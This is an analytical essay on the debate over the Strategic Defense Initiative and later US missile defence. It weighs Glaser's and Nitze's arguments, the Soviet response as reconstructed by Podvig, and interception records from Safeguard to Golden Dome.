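America's European allies relied on its threat to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded with its larger conventional army. If the Soviet Union also had a shield, that threat would be weaker. *Likely Soviet Responses to SDI* mentions the European fear that defences could "unchain" Soviet conventional forces. Cruise missiles and other low-flying weapons could still reach Europe too, and some Europeans suspected that a protected United States would leave them to defend themselves. Supporters replied that the American commitment to Europe had not changed. That was true in 1985, but it left open what would replace the nuclear threat once both shields worked.

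These objections assume different degrees of success. An arms race is most likely if the shield works well enough to frighten the Soviet Union but not well enough to make extra missiles useless. The danger during deployment would end if both sides completed their shields. The allies' problem gets worse as the shields improve. The Christian Science Monitor article, which makes most of these objections, objects to the effects of partial success but does not object to the original goal. It says that policymakers would probably agree to seek a population defence if it had even a high probability of overall success.

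### Glaser's question

Glaser questioned the goal itself. In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984), he set the technical doubts aside and supposed that both superpowers had highly effective defences. He asked whether they would be safer than under mutual vulnerability, considering both the likelihood of war and the damage it would do.

He began with perfect defences, which would prevent either country from destroying the other with missiles. But fear of nuclear war had discouraged the superpowers from fighting a conventional one, and perfect defences would remove that fear. No one could count on the defences staying perfect, either. Each side would keep looking for a way through the other's shield and would worry that the other was about to find one.

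According to an article in War on the Rocks, American leaders have long known that 100 nuclear weapons would be enough to destroy their country. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that each side has 10,000 warheads. Without defences, each has 100 times what it needs, so nothing important changes if one side secretly adds 1,000 more. If both sides have shields that stop 99.9 per cent of warheads, 10 get through. If one side then invents a decoy that reduces the other's shield to 99 per cent, 100 get through, so a change of less than one percentage point turns a terrible attack into one that destroys the country. The side with the decoy still has a good shield of its own, so it could threaten the other with little fear of retaliation.

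Glaser also considered how much retaliatory power a country would need in a world of good but imperfect defences, in a passage the philosopher Henry Shue (1985) quotes in *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence*. If Soviet leaders wanted to annihilate the United States, Glaser reasoned, their aim would presumably be to dominate the world. If defences ruled out annihilation, they might instead attack American cities and industry to weaken the country. To deter this, the United States would need to be able to weaken the Soviet Union about as much. Under mutual vulnerability a country needs only enough weapons to destroy its enemy, but in Glaser's defended world it has to match what the enemy can do, so every improvement in the enemy's missiles or shield is a reason to respond. Arms races would be harder to stop, and agreements harder to reach, because a little cheating could matter a great deal.

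Shue thought the reasoning about equal damage was groundless because it assumes that Soviet leaders were devoted to dominating the world and also weighed costs and benefits carefully. If they were "wild annihilators", the United States might need to threaten twice as much damage, and if they were careful, half might be enough. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it doesn't affect most of Glaser's case, because two countries with good shields would be much closer to the threshold, wherever it lies, than two countries with thousands of warheads to spare.

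Glaser's conclusion was cautious, as the "may" in his title suggests. He showed that nobody should assume a defended world would be better, but not that it would be worse.

His 1985 article, "Do We Want the Missile Defenses We Can Build?", turned to defences that might protect missile silos or reduce the damage from a small attack, but would leave both countries able to destroy each other. He opposed building them because the benefits would be small and the United States would lose the treaty's limits on Soviet defences. The Christian Science Monitor article reaches a similar view of silo defence. Known technology could save a quarter of the American land-based missiles, which would count as success, but the United States could keep its power to retaliate by modernising its forces instead.

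| Both sides' defences can stop | A full nuclear war would | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the warheads aimed at missile silos | Destroy both countries | Little benefit, and the treaty's limits are gone |
| A small attack on cities | Destroy both countries | Each side adds missiles in case the defences grow |
| Nearly all of a full attack | Kill many people but leave both countries standing | A small technical change could decide who survives |
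| Every warhead | Do no nuclear damage | Conventional war becomes more likely, and the shield may not stay perfect |

Improving the shield therefore does not steadily increase its value. A better shield saves more people if war comes, but it can also make the strategic balance less stable until the shield is good enough to leave a wide margin for surprises.

### The case for a defended world

Reagan argued for a shield mainly on moral grounds. He asked whether it would be better to protect lives than to avenge them, and he later spoke of freeing mankind from "the prison of mutual terror". If deterrence failed, a president without a shield could retaliate only by ordering the killing of millions of people. Donald Brennan, the strategist who popularised the abbreviation MAD for mutual assured destruction, had objected to the policy on similar grounds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow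 of MAD* quotes his view that nobody should deliberately create a system that would exterminate millions of innocent civilians if it failed.

The physicist Freeman Dyson developed this preference in *Weapons and Hope* (1984). He wanted each superpower to remain able to hurt the other as badly as it could be hurt, but to care more about protecting its own people than about destroying the enemy's. His proposal combined non-nuclear defences with deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Dyson also doubted that deterrence was as calm in practice as in theory. Shue cites his book for a clear account of why the existing plans were so dangerous. Under those plans, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first in a European war, and the Soviet Union to answer with a first strike on the United States.

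Dyson's rule of equal damage is close to the one that Shue attacked in Glaser, so Dyson and Glaser did not differ much about what deters an attack. It is harder to weigh a rarer but worse war against a more likely but smaller one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nuclear war would kill 200 million people without shields and 10 million with them. Shields would then save lives on average unless they made nuclear war more than 20 times as likely. If shields raised the chance of war over some period from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, expected deaths would still fall from 2 million to 1 million. At 25 per cent, expected deaths would be 2.5 million, and conventional wars would add to that. The dispute lasted largely because nobody had a reliable way to estimate these chances. Bar-Gill and Blum (2019), in *Defenses*, consider defences that protect civilians in war generally and also conclude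 that they can either increase or decrease overall welfare.

Deep cuts in missile numbers would meet some of Glaser's concerns. If only a handful of missiles were left in the world, a modest shield could stop them all, and hiding a few more would achieve little. According to The American Spectator's *The Reagan Doctrine*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made this argument in 1962, when he proposed that both sides disarm but keep defences in case the other cheated. But building a shield first gives the opponent a reason to keep its missiles, while cutting missiles first requires both sides to trust each other until the shields are ready.

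Supporters also denied that vulnerability was stabilising. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* called the absence of defences the root of instability in a crisis, because unprotected land-based missiles tempt the other side to attack them. According to Caldwell, supporters thought a layered shield might let through 1 per cent or less of the warheads, and that even a leaky one would leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. But this is an argument for having missiles that can survive an attack, and submarines already provided much of that protection.

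The claim about accidents is harder to answer. The threat of retaliation can't stop a missile launched by mistake. The War on the Rocks article lists several near-misses, including the decision of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, not to trust a warning of an American attack. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* mentions defence against accidental launches and attacks by smaller nations, and Reagan also had Muammar Gaddafi of Libya in mind. The Christian Science Monitor article replies that a small but sophisticated attack on one area could overwhelm a limited defence, so a country that wanted protection from every small attack would need something close to a full shield. This argument works for an attack by a clever enemy, but is much weaker for an accidental launch, which nobody has planned. A limited defence might well stop a single stray missile. Critics could still object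 that the other superpower would see it as the beginning of a full shield.

### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze had to reconcile SDI with arms control. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, he described a "strategic concept" he had worked out with George Shultz, the secretary of state. For ten years the United States would seek radical cuts in offensive nuclear arms. The United States and the Soviet Union would then move gradually towards non-nuclear defences, and might eventually eliminate nuclear weapons.

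Nitze said that the United States would not deploy new defences unless they met three standards, which the SDI office later adopted. The defences had to be effective, able to survive attack, and cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding enough defence to stop one more Soviet warhead had to cost less than adding the warhead.

The cost criterion addresses the arms race. Suppose the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $1 million and the United States has to spend $5 million to stop it. Soviet planners can then defeat the shield for a fifth of what the United States spends to maintain it, so they have a strong reason to build more warheads. If stopping the warhead costs only $500,000, the Soviet Union spends twice as much on each addition as the United States spends to counter it, and might do better to negotiate or build defences of its own. Nitze had made Chapline's condition a requirement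 a year before Chapline wrote about it.

In a crisis, both sides would be tempted to shoot first if a few cheap weapons could disable the satellites. Survivability reduces that danger, because neither side would gain much by attacking satellites that could withstand it. Strategists had argued about both problems as questions of Soviet intentions. Nitze replaced them with questions that engineers and accountants could at least try to answer. Someone who opposed SDI only because it would start an arms race now had a stated condition for dropping the objection, and better technology might satisfy it.

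Graham, the retired general, complained that the criteria were meant to kill SDI. *The Strategic Concept* also gives the reply of General William Burns, who had worked with Nitze on earlier negotiations. Burns said the criteria were a formula for killing an early and imprudent deployment, when nobody knew what the country would deploy or whether it would work. Congress later wrote the criteria into law.

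The criteria did not address several worries. The cost test assumes that Soviet leaders would stop building when it became a bad bargain, but *Likely Soviet Responses to SDI* expected them to spend whatever they thought the threat required. A shield that passed the test at one year's prices could fail it later if someone invented a better decoy. If the Soviet Union built defences that met the same standards, the result would be the world Glaser had described, in which allies were exposed and the balance was sensitive to small changes. The cost test could also reject a worthwhile thin shield against accidental launches, because the price of an extra Soviet warhead has little to do with whether the shield can stop one stray missile.

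## How one critic can consistently make both objections

Many of SDI's opponents said both that the shield would fail and that it would be dangerous. Andrew Pakula, who sat on the steering committee of Psychologists for Social Responsibility, made both objections on a single magazine page in *President Reagan's 'Star Wars' Plan Is No Mere Bargaining Chip* (1985). He wrote that a significant proportion of American physicists and engineers thought a working shield infeasible for the foreseeable future, and that if they were right, the government would waste the $26 billion it proposed to spend. He also called it "not unreasonable" of the Soviet Union to think that space weapons would let the United States strike first with relative impunity.

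SDI's defenders could reply by asking why Moscow would fear a shield that couldn't work. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (2 October 1985) comes close to making this argument. It noted that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was offering "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons if the United States gave up SDI, and it explained the Soviet campaign against the programme partly by a fear that superior technology would bring the Americans rapid progress. It did not put the question to the critics, but doing so is easy, since people don't usually make concessions to stop something they expect to fail. Devlin's *Light Sabres in Space* (1997) later asked, without accusing the critics of inconsistency, why a research programme with such serious technical problems had disturbed the Soviet Union so much.

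The question has a weakness as a charge of inconsistency, because it sets an American critic's forecast against a Soviet leader's fear, and the two people may disagree about the odds. The Soviet leader may also fear something less than a complete shield. People can also dread something they don't expect to happen. Pakula quotes the US secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, as calling a Soviet defence in space "one of the most threatening prospects I could imagine". Weinberger could say that without believing the Soviet Union was about to build one.

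### Losing either way

A critic can combine the objections in a dilemma. The shield will either fail, which would waste the country's money, or work, which would do harm. In both cases, the country should not build it.

The argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on the odds. Rearranging the formula for expected value, where p is the chance of success, gives

EV = p(S − K) + (1 − p)(F − K)

The first bracket is the net result of success and the second is the net result of failure. EV is an average of the two, weighted by p, so if both are negative, EV is negative whatever p is. A critic who argues this way can think the shield very unlikely to work or have no opinion on whether it will.

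But both halves need an argument, even "if it fails, it wastes money", because a failed programme can still bring benefits. Caldwell reports estimates for a complete SDI system that ran from $60 billion to over $1 trillion. Yet Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has long felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War although nobody ever built the shield, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. In 1985 some American policymakers wanted SDI mainly as something to trade for cuts in Soviet missiles, which would have been a benefit even if the shield never worked.

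Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Let the attempt cost 26 and let a working shield do harm of 100. If failure brings nothing, EV = −26 − 100p, which is always negative, and the dilemma holds. If even a failed programme brings benefits worth 40, EV = 14 − 140p, which is positive as long as p is below 0.1. The project is then worth attempting only if it is almost certain to fail. That sounds absurd, but it is roughly the position of someone who wanted to trade SDI away and would have been alarmed to see it deployed. (Such a person also needed the Soviet Union to rate its chances higher.)

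For the other half of the dilemma, the critic must argue that a working shield would be worse than none. Glaser's argument supports this only as a possibility. Without this half, the critic has only an ordinary feasibility objection, which a supporter who expects the shield to work can ignore.

The dilemma also changes which replies are adequate. SDI's supporters often stressed that it was only a research programme and that any decision to deploy would come later. This is a reasonable answer to someone who only doubts that the shield would work, because research might settle the doubt. But someone who accepts both halves of the dilemma would oppose deployment whatever the research found. They might still support some research for another reason, such as insurance against a Soviet breakthrough.

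### How Moscow responded to a shield it doubted

A country has to prepare for its enemy's shield before it knows whether the shield works, because new missiles take years to develop. Suppose a Soviet planner gives the shield a 10 per cent chance of working. Being unprepared for a working shield would mean a loss of 1,000, while developing countermeasures means a certain loss of 50. The expected loss from waiting is 100, so the planner prepares, despite thinking that the shield will probably fail. If those preparations make the United States less safe, the programme does harm even if the shield never works. This is true whatever chance the American critic gives the shield, because the Soviet response depends on the planner's estimate.

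Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. Within days of Reagan's speech, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, publicly warned of a runaway race in all types of strategic arms. Much less happened in private. Kataev's notes cover about 20 meetings that the commission in charge of the arms industry held in the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig could not link any of them to the American plan.

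Soviet experts had good reason for doubt. Their own programme to shoot down warheads with lasers had ended in 1978 without reaching the necessary performance. After Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototype beam weapons before about 2000.

The arms industry asked for a matching programme anyway. On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research packages, one mainly on ground-based defences and the other on weapons in space. The research was meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a layered defence of its own. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The ministries also added nearly all the country's existing satellite and launcher programmes, which Podvig thinks was probably a way to secure their funding. He found that the industry was enthusiastic about Reagan's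 initiative, while the political and military leaders who worried about its effects had no alternative plan. So part of the answer to the defenders' question is that some powerful people in Moscow did not fear SDI and used it as a reason to build more weapons.

One of their projects was a laser satellite called Skif. The government ordered an early launch of a mock-up, but by the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to limit weapons in space, and officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The mock-up was launched on 15 May 1987 and failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Podvig judges that the failure probably spared the Soviet Union a diplomatic setback, since a success would have been worse for its negotiators.

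By then Soviet officials were turning to cheaper measures, most of which used proven technology. Two days after Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on arms cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The government approved a set of them in the summer of 1987. Engineers proposed missiles that burned out sooner and missiles that rotated so that a laser would heat them less. They also studied a heavy missile with eight separate second stages, to give the defence several targets early in its flight instead of one. Other projects would have attacked the American satellites directly. The Soviet Union never deployed the new missile measures, which were planned in case arms control failed, but in 1990 it tested an anti-satellite interceptor and a gliding warhead that could evade defences.

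Podvig concludes that SDI made arms control harder. At Reykjavik the Soviet Union withdrew sweeping concessions when the United States refused to limit the programme. He found no sign that Soviet leaders considered trading their missiles for limits on SDI. They already wanted both sides to cut their missiles, and thought this impossible while defences were unlimited. This weakens the argument from Gorbachev's offers, because a government may offer to do what it already wants to do. Podvig also thinks that if the two countries had not begun to disarm, they would have entered a new round of the arms race whether or not SDI's technology met early expectations. Soviet anti-satellite weapons and improved missiles would then have made the nuclear balance less stable. His judgement supports the critics who warned that SDI could do harm even if it didn't work, although it concerns events that did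 not happen.

The actual harm was smaller than many critics had feared. In 1987, once Soviet officials were confident in their countermeasures, they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig found no evidence that responding to SDI put much extra strain on the Soviet economy, which counts against one popular account of how the programme helped end the Cold War. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* likewise says that the Soviet government thought deployment unlikely, planned cheap countermeasures and did not panic.

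Devlin, who wrote before Kataev's papers were available, gives Soviet fear a larger role. He cites the American ambassador's impression that the Soviets generally believed the United States could build a missile shield if it chose to. He also says they expected the research to improve NATO's conventional weapons, for example with better sensors for attacking tanks. Podvig's documents are better evidence of what Soviet planners did, but the two accounts are compatible, because the fear of better anti-tank weapons did not depend on whether a missile shield would work.

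If the Soviets feared SDI less as they grew more confident in their countermeasures, people who argued publicly that the shield was hopeless may even have reduced the danger they warned about. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists worked closely with American colleagues on public reports about SDI's technology. On this view, SDI's defenders made the harm more likely when they said the Soviets were right to be afraid.

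### Useless as a shield, useful after a first strike

The dilemma leaves out the case in which a shield partly works. Suppose a country has 300 interceptors, each of which destroys one warhead, and its enemy has 2,000 warheads. If the enemy launches them all, 1,700 arrive and the country is destroyed. If the country instead attacks first and destroys most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, the enemy retaliates with only 400 warheads, and 100 get through.

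| Who strikes first | Warheads that arrive without a shield | Warheads that arrive with 300 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| The shield's owner | 400 | 100 |

The same interceptors stop 15 per cent of the full attack and 75 per cent of the retaliation. With 80 more interceptors, 1,620 warheads would still get through in the full attack, but only 20 in the retaliation. A critic can therefore combine a feasibility objection with a warning about partial success, saying without contradiction that the system would fail to protect people but would still help an aggressor.

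A hundred warheads could still destroy the United States, so the smaller shield would hardly make a first strike attractive to a sane president. But the enemy's planners have to allow for less cautious presidents and for more interceptors later. American intelligence analysts reasoned similarly about Soviet defences. In an estimate that Podvig quotes, they doubted that the Soviets would have high confidence in stopping a full American attack, but thought they would see "considerable value" in weakening a retaliation by American forces that had already suffered losses. Soviet officials needed only to apply the same reasoning to an American shield. This answers the defenders' question better than supposing that Moscow secretly expected Reagan's plan to succeed.

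Pakula wrote that even a shield that stopped 90 per cent of missiles would let through enough to cause enormous damage. This seems to conflict with his claim that a country with a shield could strike first with relative impunity. The two claims are consistent if the first concerns a full Soviet attack and the second concerns retaliation already weakened by a first strike. Pakula did not explain this, so a reader could reasonably think he had contradicted himself.

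The example depends heavily on how many missiles the first strike destroys. If 1,600 warheads survived on submarines and mobile launchers, 300 interceptors would do little to protect an aggressor, because 1,300 warheads would still arrive. The example also depends on whether the interceptors can survive. If the enemy could destroy them all at the start of its own attack, they would be useful only to a country that strikes first. Their owner would still face only 100 warheads after striking first, but 2,000 after waiting.

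Both conditions were important in Kent and DeValk's (1986) *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND. Kent and DeValk developed a way to compare the two countries' ability to defend themselves against ballistic missiles, which they called "defense potential". They found that the United States could get from the forces of the time to Reagan's goal without passing through a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first. This required highly survivable defences, which the countries would add to their existing missile forces. A stable transition became less likely if the defences were vulnerable to attack, or if both countries kept deploying weapons that could destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos, without doing more to protect their own missiles.

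The result counts against the view that every partial shield must be destabilising, though it covers only ballistic missiles, not bombers or cruise missiles. It also supports SDI less than it first seems to. The United States was modernising its offensive missiles, and many physicists doubted that the satellites would survive, so critics had reason to expect conditions in which a shield would be destabilising. But that was a forecast about engineering and policy, and tougher satellites or better-protected missiles on both sides could have proved it wrong.

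### When the objections do contradict each other

A critic does make a mistake by assuming both failure and full success in the same scenario. For example, someone might argue that the shield is pointless because 1,700 warheads will get through, and also that the United States will be free to bully the Soviet Union because no warhead can reach it. These claims can't both be true of the same shield facing the same attack. The figures of 1,700 and 100 in the interceptor example are consistent because they describe attacks of different sizes.

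A critic can easily make the same mistake about cost. If they say that SDI will cost $1 trillion, near the top of the range that Caldwell reports, they should not then judge it by how many missiles a $60 billion version would let through. A similar mistake is possible with probabilities. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the shield will fail can give it only a 10 per cent chance of working. They may reasonably worry about that 10 per cent, since a nuclear war would be so terrible, but they can't treat both the waste from a failed shield and the danger from a working one as almost certain.

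Sigmund Freud told a story about this sort of reasoning while analysing one of his own dreams, in which he found several incompatible excuses for a patient's continuing pains. A man's neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. The man replies that he returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Any one of these defences would clear him, but they can't all be true.

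A lawyer could use all three defences by pleading in the alternative. The client never borrowed the kettle. If the court finds that he did, he returned it undamaged. If it finds that he returned it damaged, the holes were already there when he borrowed it. Each later defence matters only if the court rejects the one before it, so the lawyer never needs two of them to be true. "It won't work, and if it does, it will be dangerous" has the same structure. The man sounds dishonest because he knows whether he borrowed the kettle. Nobody in 1985 knew whether the shield would work, so its critics had better reason to prepare for being wrong. They also had more to prove, because the man needs only one good defence, while their dilemma fails if either half is false.

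Supporters of missile defence could also seem to contradict themselves. In its October 1985 paper, the Heritage Foundation opposed a ban on research because the Soviets had a considerable lead in certain kinds of missile-defence technology and in deployed systems. It opposed a ban on testing partly because this would stop the United States from exploiting its own technological lead. These claims are consistent if the Soviets led in deployed systems and the Americans led in the ability to invent better ones.

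In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman looked for conflicts of this kind among arguments against social reform. He named three such arguments, in a passage that *Reactionary rhetoric* reproduces. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the condition it aims to remedy, the futility thesis is that it will fail to "make a dent", and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier achievement. Futility is a feasibility objection. Jeopardy is close to a desirability objection, because the reform may do what its backers promise and still do too much harm elsewhere. Perversity can resemble either, depending on how the reform's goal is defined. For example, a missile shield that made nuclear war more likely would be a perverse failure if SDI's goal was to make Americans safer, but if the goal was only to stop missiles, the shield could succeed and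 still endanger peace.

Hirschman thought that futility and perversity conflict. The blog post *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013) explains his main example. The political scientist Charles Murray argued that welfare payments encourage poor people to stay out of work. The economist George Stigler argued that middle-class voters divert the money to themselves. If none of the money reaches the poor, it can't change how they behave.

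A reviewer in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, doubted that the two arguments conflict in practice. Suppose $60 of every $100 goes to administrators and other middle-class people, and $40 reaches poor families. The $40 might discourage someone from taking a job without lifting anyone out of poverty. As with the interceptors, the arguments are compatible if the program partly works, and they conflict only if someone insists that no money gets through. Murray and Stigler were also different people, and Hirschman did not accuse any particular thinker of holding both views. A physicist who thought SDI useless and a strategist who feared it would work too well could each be consistent, even if a campaign that repeated both arguments was not.

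Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, points out that telling people an action will have no important consequences deters them much less than telling them it will have very unpleasant ones. A critic who has shown only that a project will achieve nothing therefore has a motive to add that it is dangerous, and may not check whether the danger depends on the project working.

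## What happened to the objections as missile defence improved

It is hard to tell from about sixty years of American missile defence which critics doubted only that a shield would work. Successful tests should have won those critics over, but the stated goal kept changing.

| Date and system | Stated goal | What the defence had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1967, Sentinel | Protect cities from China | A few simple missiles |
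| 1969, Safeguard | Protect missile silos from the Soviet Union | Enough warheads to leave some silos standing |
| 1983, SDI | Protect the whole population | Nearly all of several thousand warheads |
| 1987, SDI's Phase 1 | Strengthen deterrence | 30 per cent of a Soviet attack |
| 1991, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes | Protect against accidents, terrorists and small nuclear states | Up to 100 missiles |
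| 2002, Ground-based Midcourse Defense | Protect against countries such as North Korea | A few missiles |
| 2025, Golden Dome | Protect against any attacker, including Russia and China | Ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles |

### A moving goal

In 1965 the US Army wanted to deploy interceptors against Soviet missiles, and McNamara refused. Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, gives two reasons. McNamara expected the equipment to become obsolete quickly, and studies suggested that the same money would save more American lives if spent helping American missiles penetrate Soviet defences. President Johnson overruled him in 1967, when an election was approaching and China had just tested a hydrogen bomb. McNamara then announced Sentinel, a "thin" defence against China, in the same speech in which he dismissed a shield against the Soviet Union.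 The two positions were consistent because China would have only a few unsophisticated missiles for years to come. He later admitted that he had announced Sentinel because of pressure from Congress.

Ten of Sentinel's fifteen sites were planned near large cities, where people protested. The interceptors would carry nuclear warheads that might explode by accident, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that the bases would attract enemy fire. These objections applied whether or not Sentinel could stop a Chinese missile. The Nixon administration answered them in 1969 by moving the interceptors to missile fields and renaming the system Safeguard.

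Protecting silos is much easier than protecting cities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence stops 30 per cent of warheads. If the Soviet Union fires 10,000 at American cities, 7,000 arrive and the defence has failed. If it instead fires two at each of 1,000 silos, the defence stops both warheads at about 9 per cent of the silos, so about 90 missiles survive to retaliate. "It won't work" is therefore true of using this defence to protect cities, but arguably false of using the same defence to protect silos.

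Safeguard had an easier goal than Sentinel, but it kept Sentinel's design, which suited a different goal and included a few large radars that an attacker could easily damage. By April 1970, President Nixon knew that Bell Labs, the main contractor, did not believe the system could do its job. Engineers also feared that the system's own interceptors would blind its radars when they exploded. The Army completed one site, in North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted on 2 October 1975 to shut it down, just after it became operational.

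Reagan's speech in 1983 brought back the hardest goal, and by 1987 the Defense Department was planning a first phase that would stop 30 per cent of an attack. The Heritage Foundation defended this figure in 1988, arguing that perfection was a false standard and that even a partial defence would save millions of lives. It also denied that building the shield in phases meant giving up on a comprehensive one. Spinardi agrees that the demand for perfection belongs to a particular period, not to missile defence in general. But critics had good reason to demand it of SDI, because Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

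After the Cold War the goal shrank again. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Defending America* describes American policy as fairly consistent after President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty to build a limited defence against states such as North Korea. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the law. President Donald Trump ordered a defence against all attackers in January 2025 and said in May that its success rate would be "very close to 100 percent", according to 404 Media's *Scientists Explain Why Trump's $175 Billion Golden Dome Is a Fantasy*. He said it would complete the job Reagan had started. Objections that had lost much of their relevance while the goal was limited applied again.

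### Hitting a warhead in space

Safeguard's interceptors needed nuclear warheads because their guidance could only bring them near the target. In the 1970s Army engineers proposed an interceptor that would use an infrared sensor to detect a warhead against the cold of space and steer into it. The secretary of the Army was sceptical because earlier interceptors had needed a lethal radius of about a mile, and this one would need a direct hit. He eventually approved a series of flights called the Homing Overlay Experiment. The first three missed, and the fourth destroyed its target on 10 June 1984.

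That one hit refuted anyone who thought such a collision was impossible, but it did much less to answer people who doubted that a shield could deal with thousands of warheads and decoys.

The present Ground-based Midcourse Defense uses the same principle. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American Physical Society, counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999. If that rate held in war, and each interceptor's chance were independent of the others', four interceptors would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping one warhead. Forty interceptors, four per warhead, would have about a two-in-three chance of stopping all of ten warheads. If each warhead came with one decoy that the defence couldn't tell from it, there would be only two interceptors for each of the twenty targets, and the chance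 of stopping all ten warheads would fall to about one in ten.

Even these figures may overstate the system's performance. Staff timed each successful test so that sunlight would make the target bright against a dark background. Only two tests used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. The Army has never tested the system against several missiles at once. The interceptors also share designs and sensors, so a flaw that makes one miss may make them all miss.

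A different interceptor, launched from a navy ship, destroyed an intercontinental-range target in November 2020. Missile defence had clearly improved since 1984. But the ship had to move to a better position during the test, even though conditions were highly favourable, and the interceptor would face the same problem with decoys.

### Rockets, Scuds and Iranian missiles

Performance in combat has influenced the politics of missile defence more than test results have. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States used Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft missile, against Iraq's Scud missiles. Patriot appeared to succeed, and later that year Congress passed a bipartisan act in favour of deploying a national missile defence. A House committee afterwards found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds.

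Israel's Iron Dome has a better record, but against easier targets. It stops rockets with a range of up to about 70 kilometres, many of them home-made. Lamb and colleagues report claims that it disables 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, or 40 to 45 per cent of those launched at the area it defends. The second figure is lower because Iron Dome engages only about half of the rockets, and its operators let those heading for open ground fall. There is also a dispute about what counts as a success. The interceptor explodes near the rocket instead of hitting it. Lamb and colleagues, citing a 2014 analysis by the physicist Theodore Postol, explain that the fragments disable the rocket only if the interceptor gets close enough from the right direction. An explosion in the sky is therefore weak evidence that the warhead is harmless.

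Iran's first direct attack on Israel, on 13 April 2024, was a harder test. Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles, along with drones and cruise missiles, after giving advance warning. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Of the remaining 60 or so, about ten hit their targets and perhaps another ten landed well away from them. Lamb and colleagues estimate that Israeli and American defences intercepted 60 to 80 per cent.

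Damage was slight, so the defence worked by any reasonable standard for an attack on air bases with conventional explosives. At the same interception rate, 12 to 24 of 60 nuclear warheads aimed at cities would have got through. Long-range warheads are also much faster, at more than 7 kilometres a second compared with about 3 for the Iranian missiles and 1 for Iron Dome's targets. Grego (2025), in *Calls for U.S. Iron Dome "a Fantasy"*, called Iron Dome's apparent successes "not relevant to US homeland defense". That is a fair reply to anyone who treats Iron Dome's task and US homeland defence as the same problem. The interceptions in 2024 still rule out the broader claim that nobody can reliably intercept ballistic missiles in combat.

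### The physicists' study of 2025

Lamb and his colleagues asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. They left out Russia and China, whose forces are much larger and more advanced. They concluded that current American capability is low and will probably stay low.

The physicists first published the study in 2022, and the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed it, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office says the ground-based system has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists grant that it may provide "some capability" against such an attack, but the two sides disagree about what North Korea would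 actually send.

American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that countries such as North Korea would probably have countermeasures by the time they flew long-range missiles. North Korea has since tested manoeuvring warheads on shorter-range missiles. In June 2024 it claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy, though the test probably failed. It has not shown that any of these technologies works on an intercontinental missile, so the physicists are relying partly on what it could do. As with Parnas's missing specification, the defender needs information that the enemy controls. Relying on what an enemy could do is sensible when planning a defence, but it leaves room for a more hopeful estimate.

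### Cheaper launches and faster missiles

Attacking missiles during the boost phase would avoid the problem of lightweight decoys, which a missile releases later. The 2025 study found that interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea might stop its liquid-fuel missiles, but would have little or no ability to protect the whole continental United States from its faster-burning solid-fuel ones. Interceptors in orbit would not need a base nearby, but only a few would be in range at any moment.

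| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

North Korea's Hwasong-15, first tested in 2017, burns for about 289 seconds. Its Hwasong-18, first tested in 2023, burns for only about 170, so an interceptor has to be much closer to reach it in time. This made the defender's task at least four times as large in six years. North Korea had other reasons to switch to solid fuel, which makes missiles easier to hide and quicker to launch.

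Critics of missile defence could consistently call defences difficult and expensive but countermeasures easy and cheap, because shortening the burn of one missile can be cheaper than adding thousands of satellites. The Heritage Foundation said in 1988 that this was a contradiction. It also predicted that missiles with a much shorter boost phase would be slow and costly to build. North Korea's Hwasong-18 has not refuted that prediction, because it burns for much longer than the missiles Heritage had in mind, which burned out in 60 to 100 seconds.

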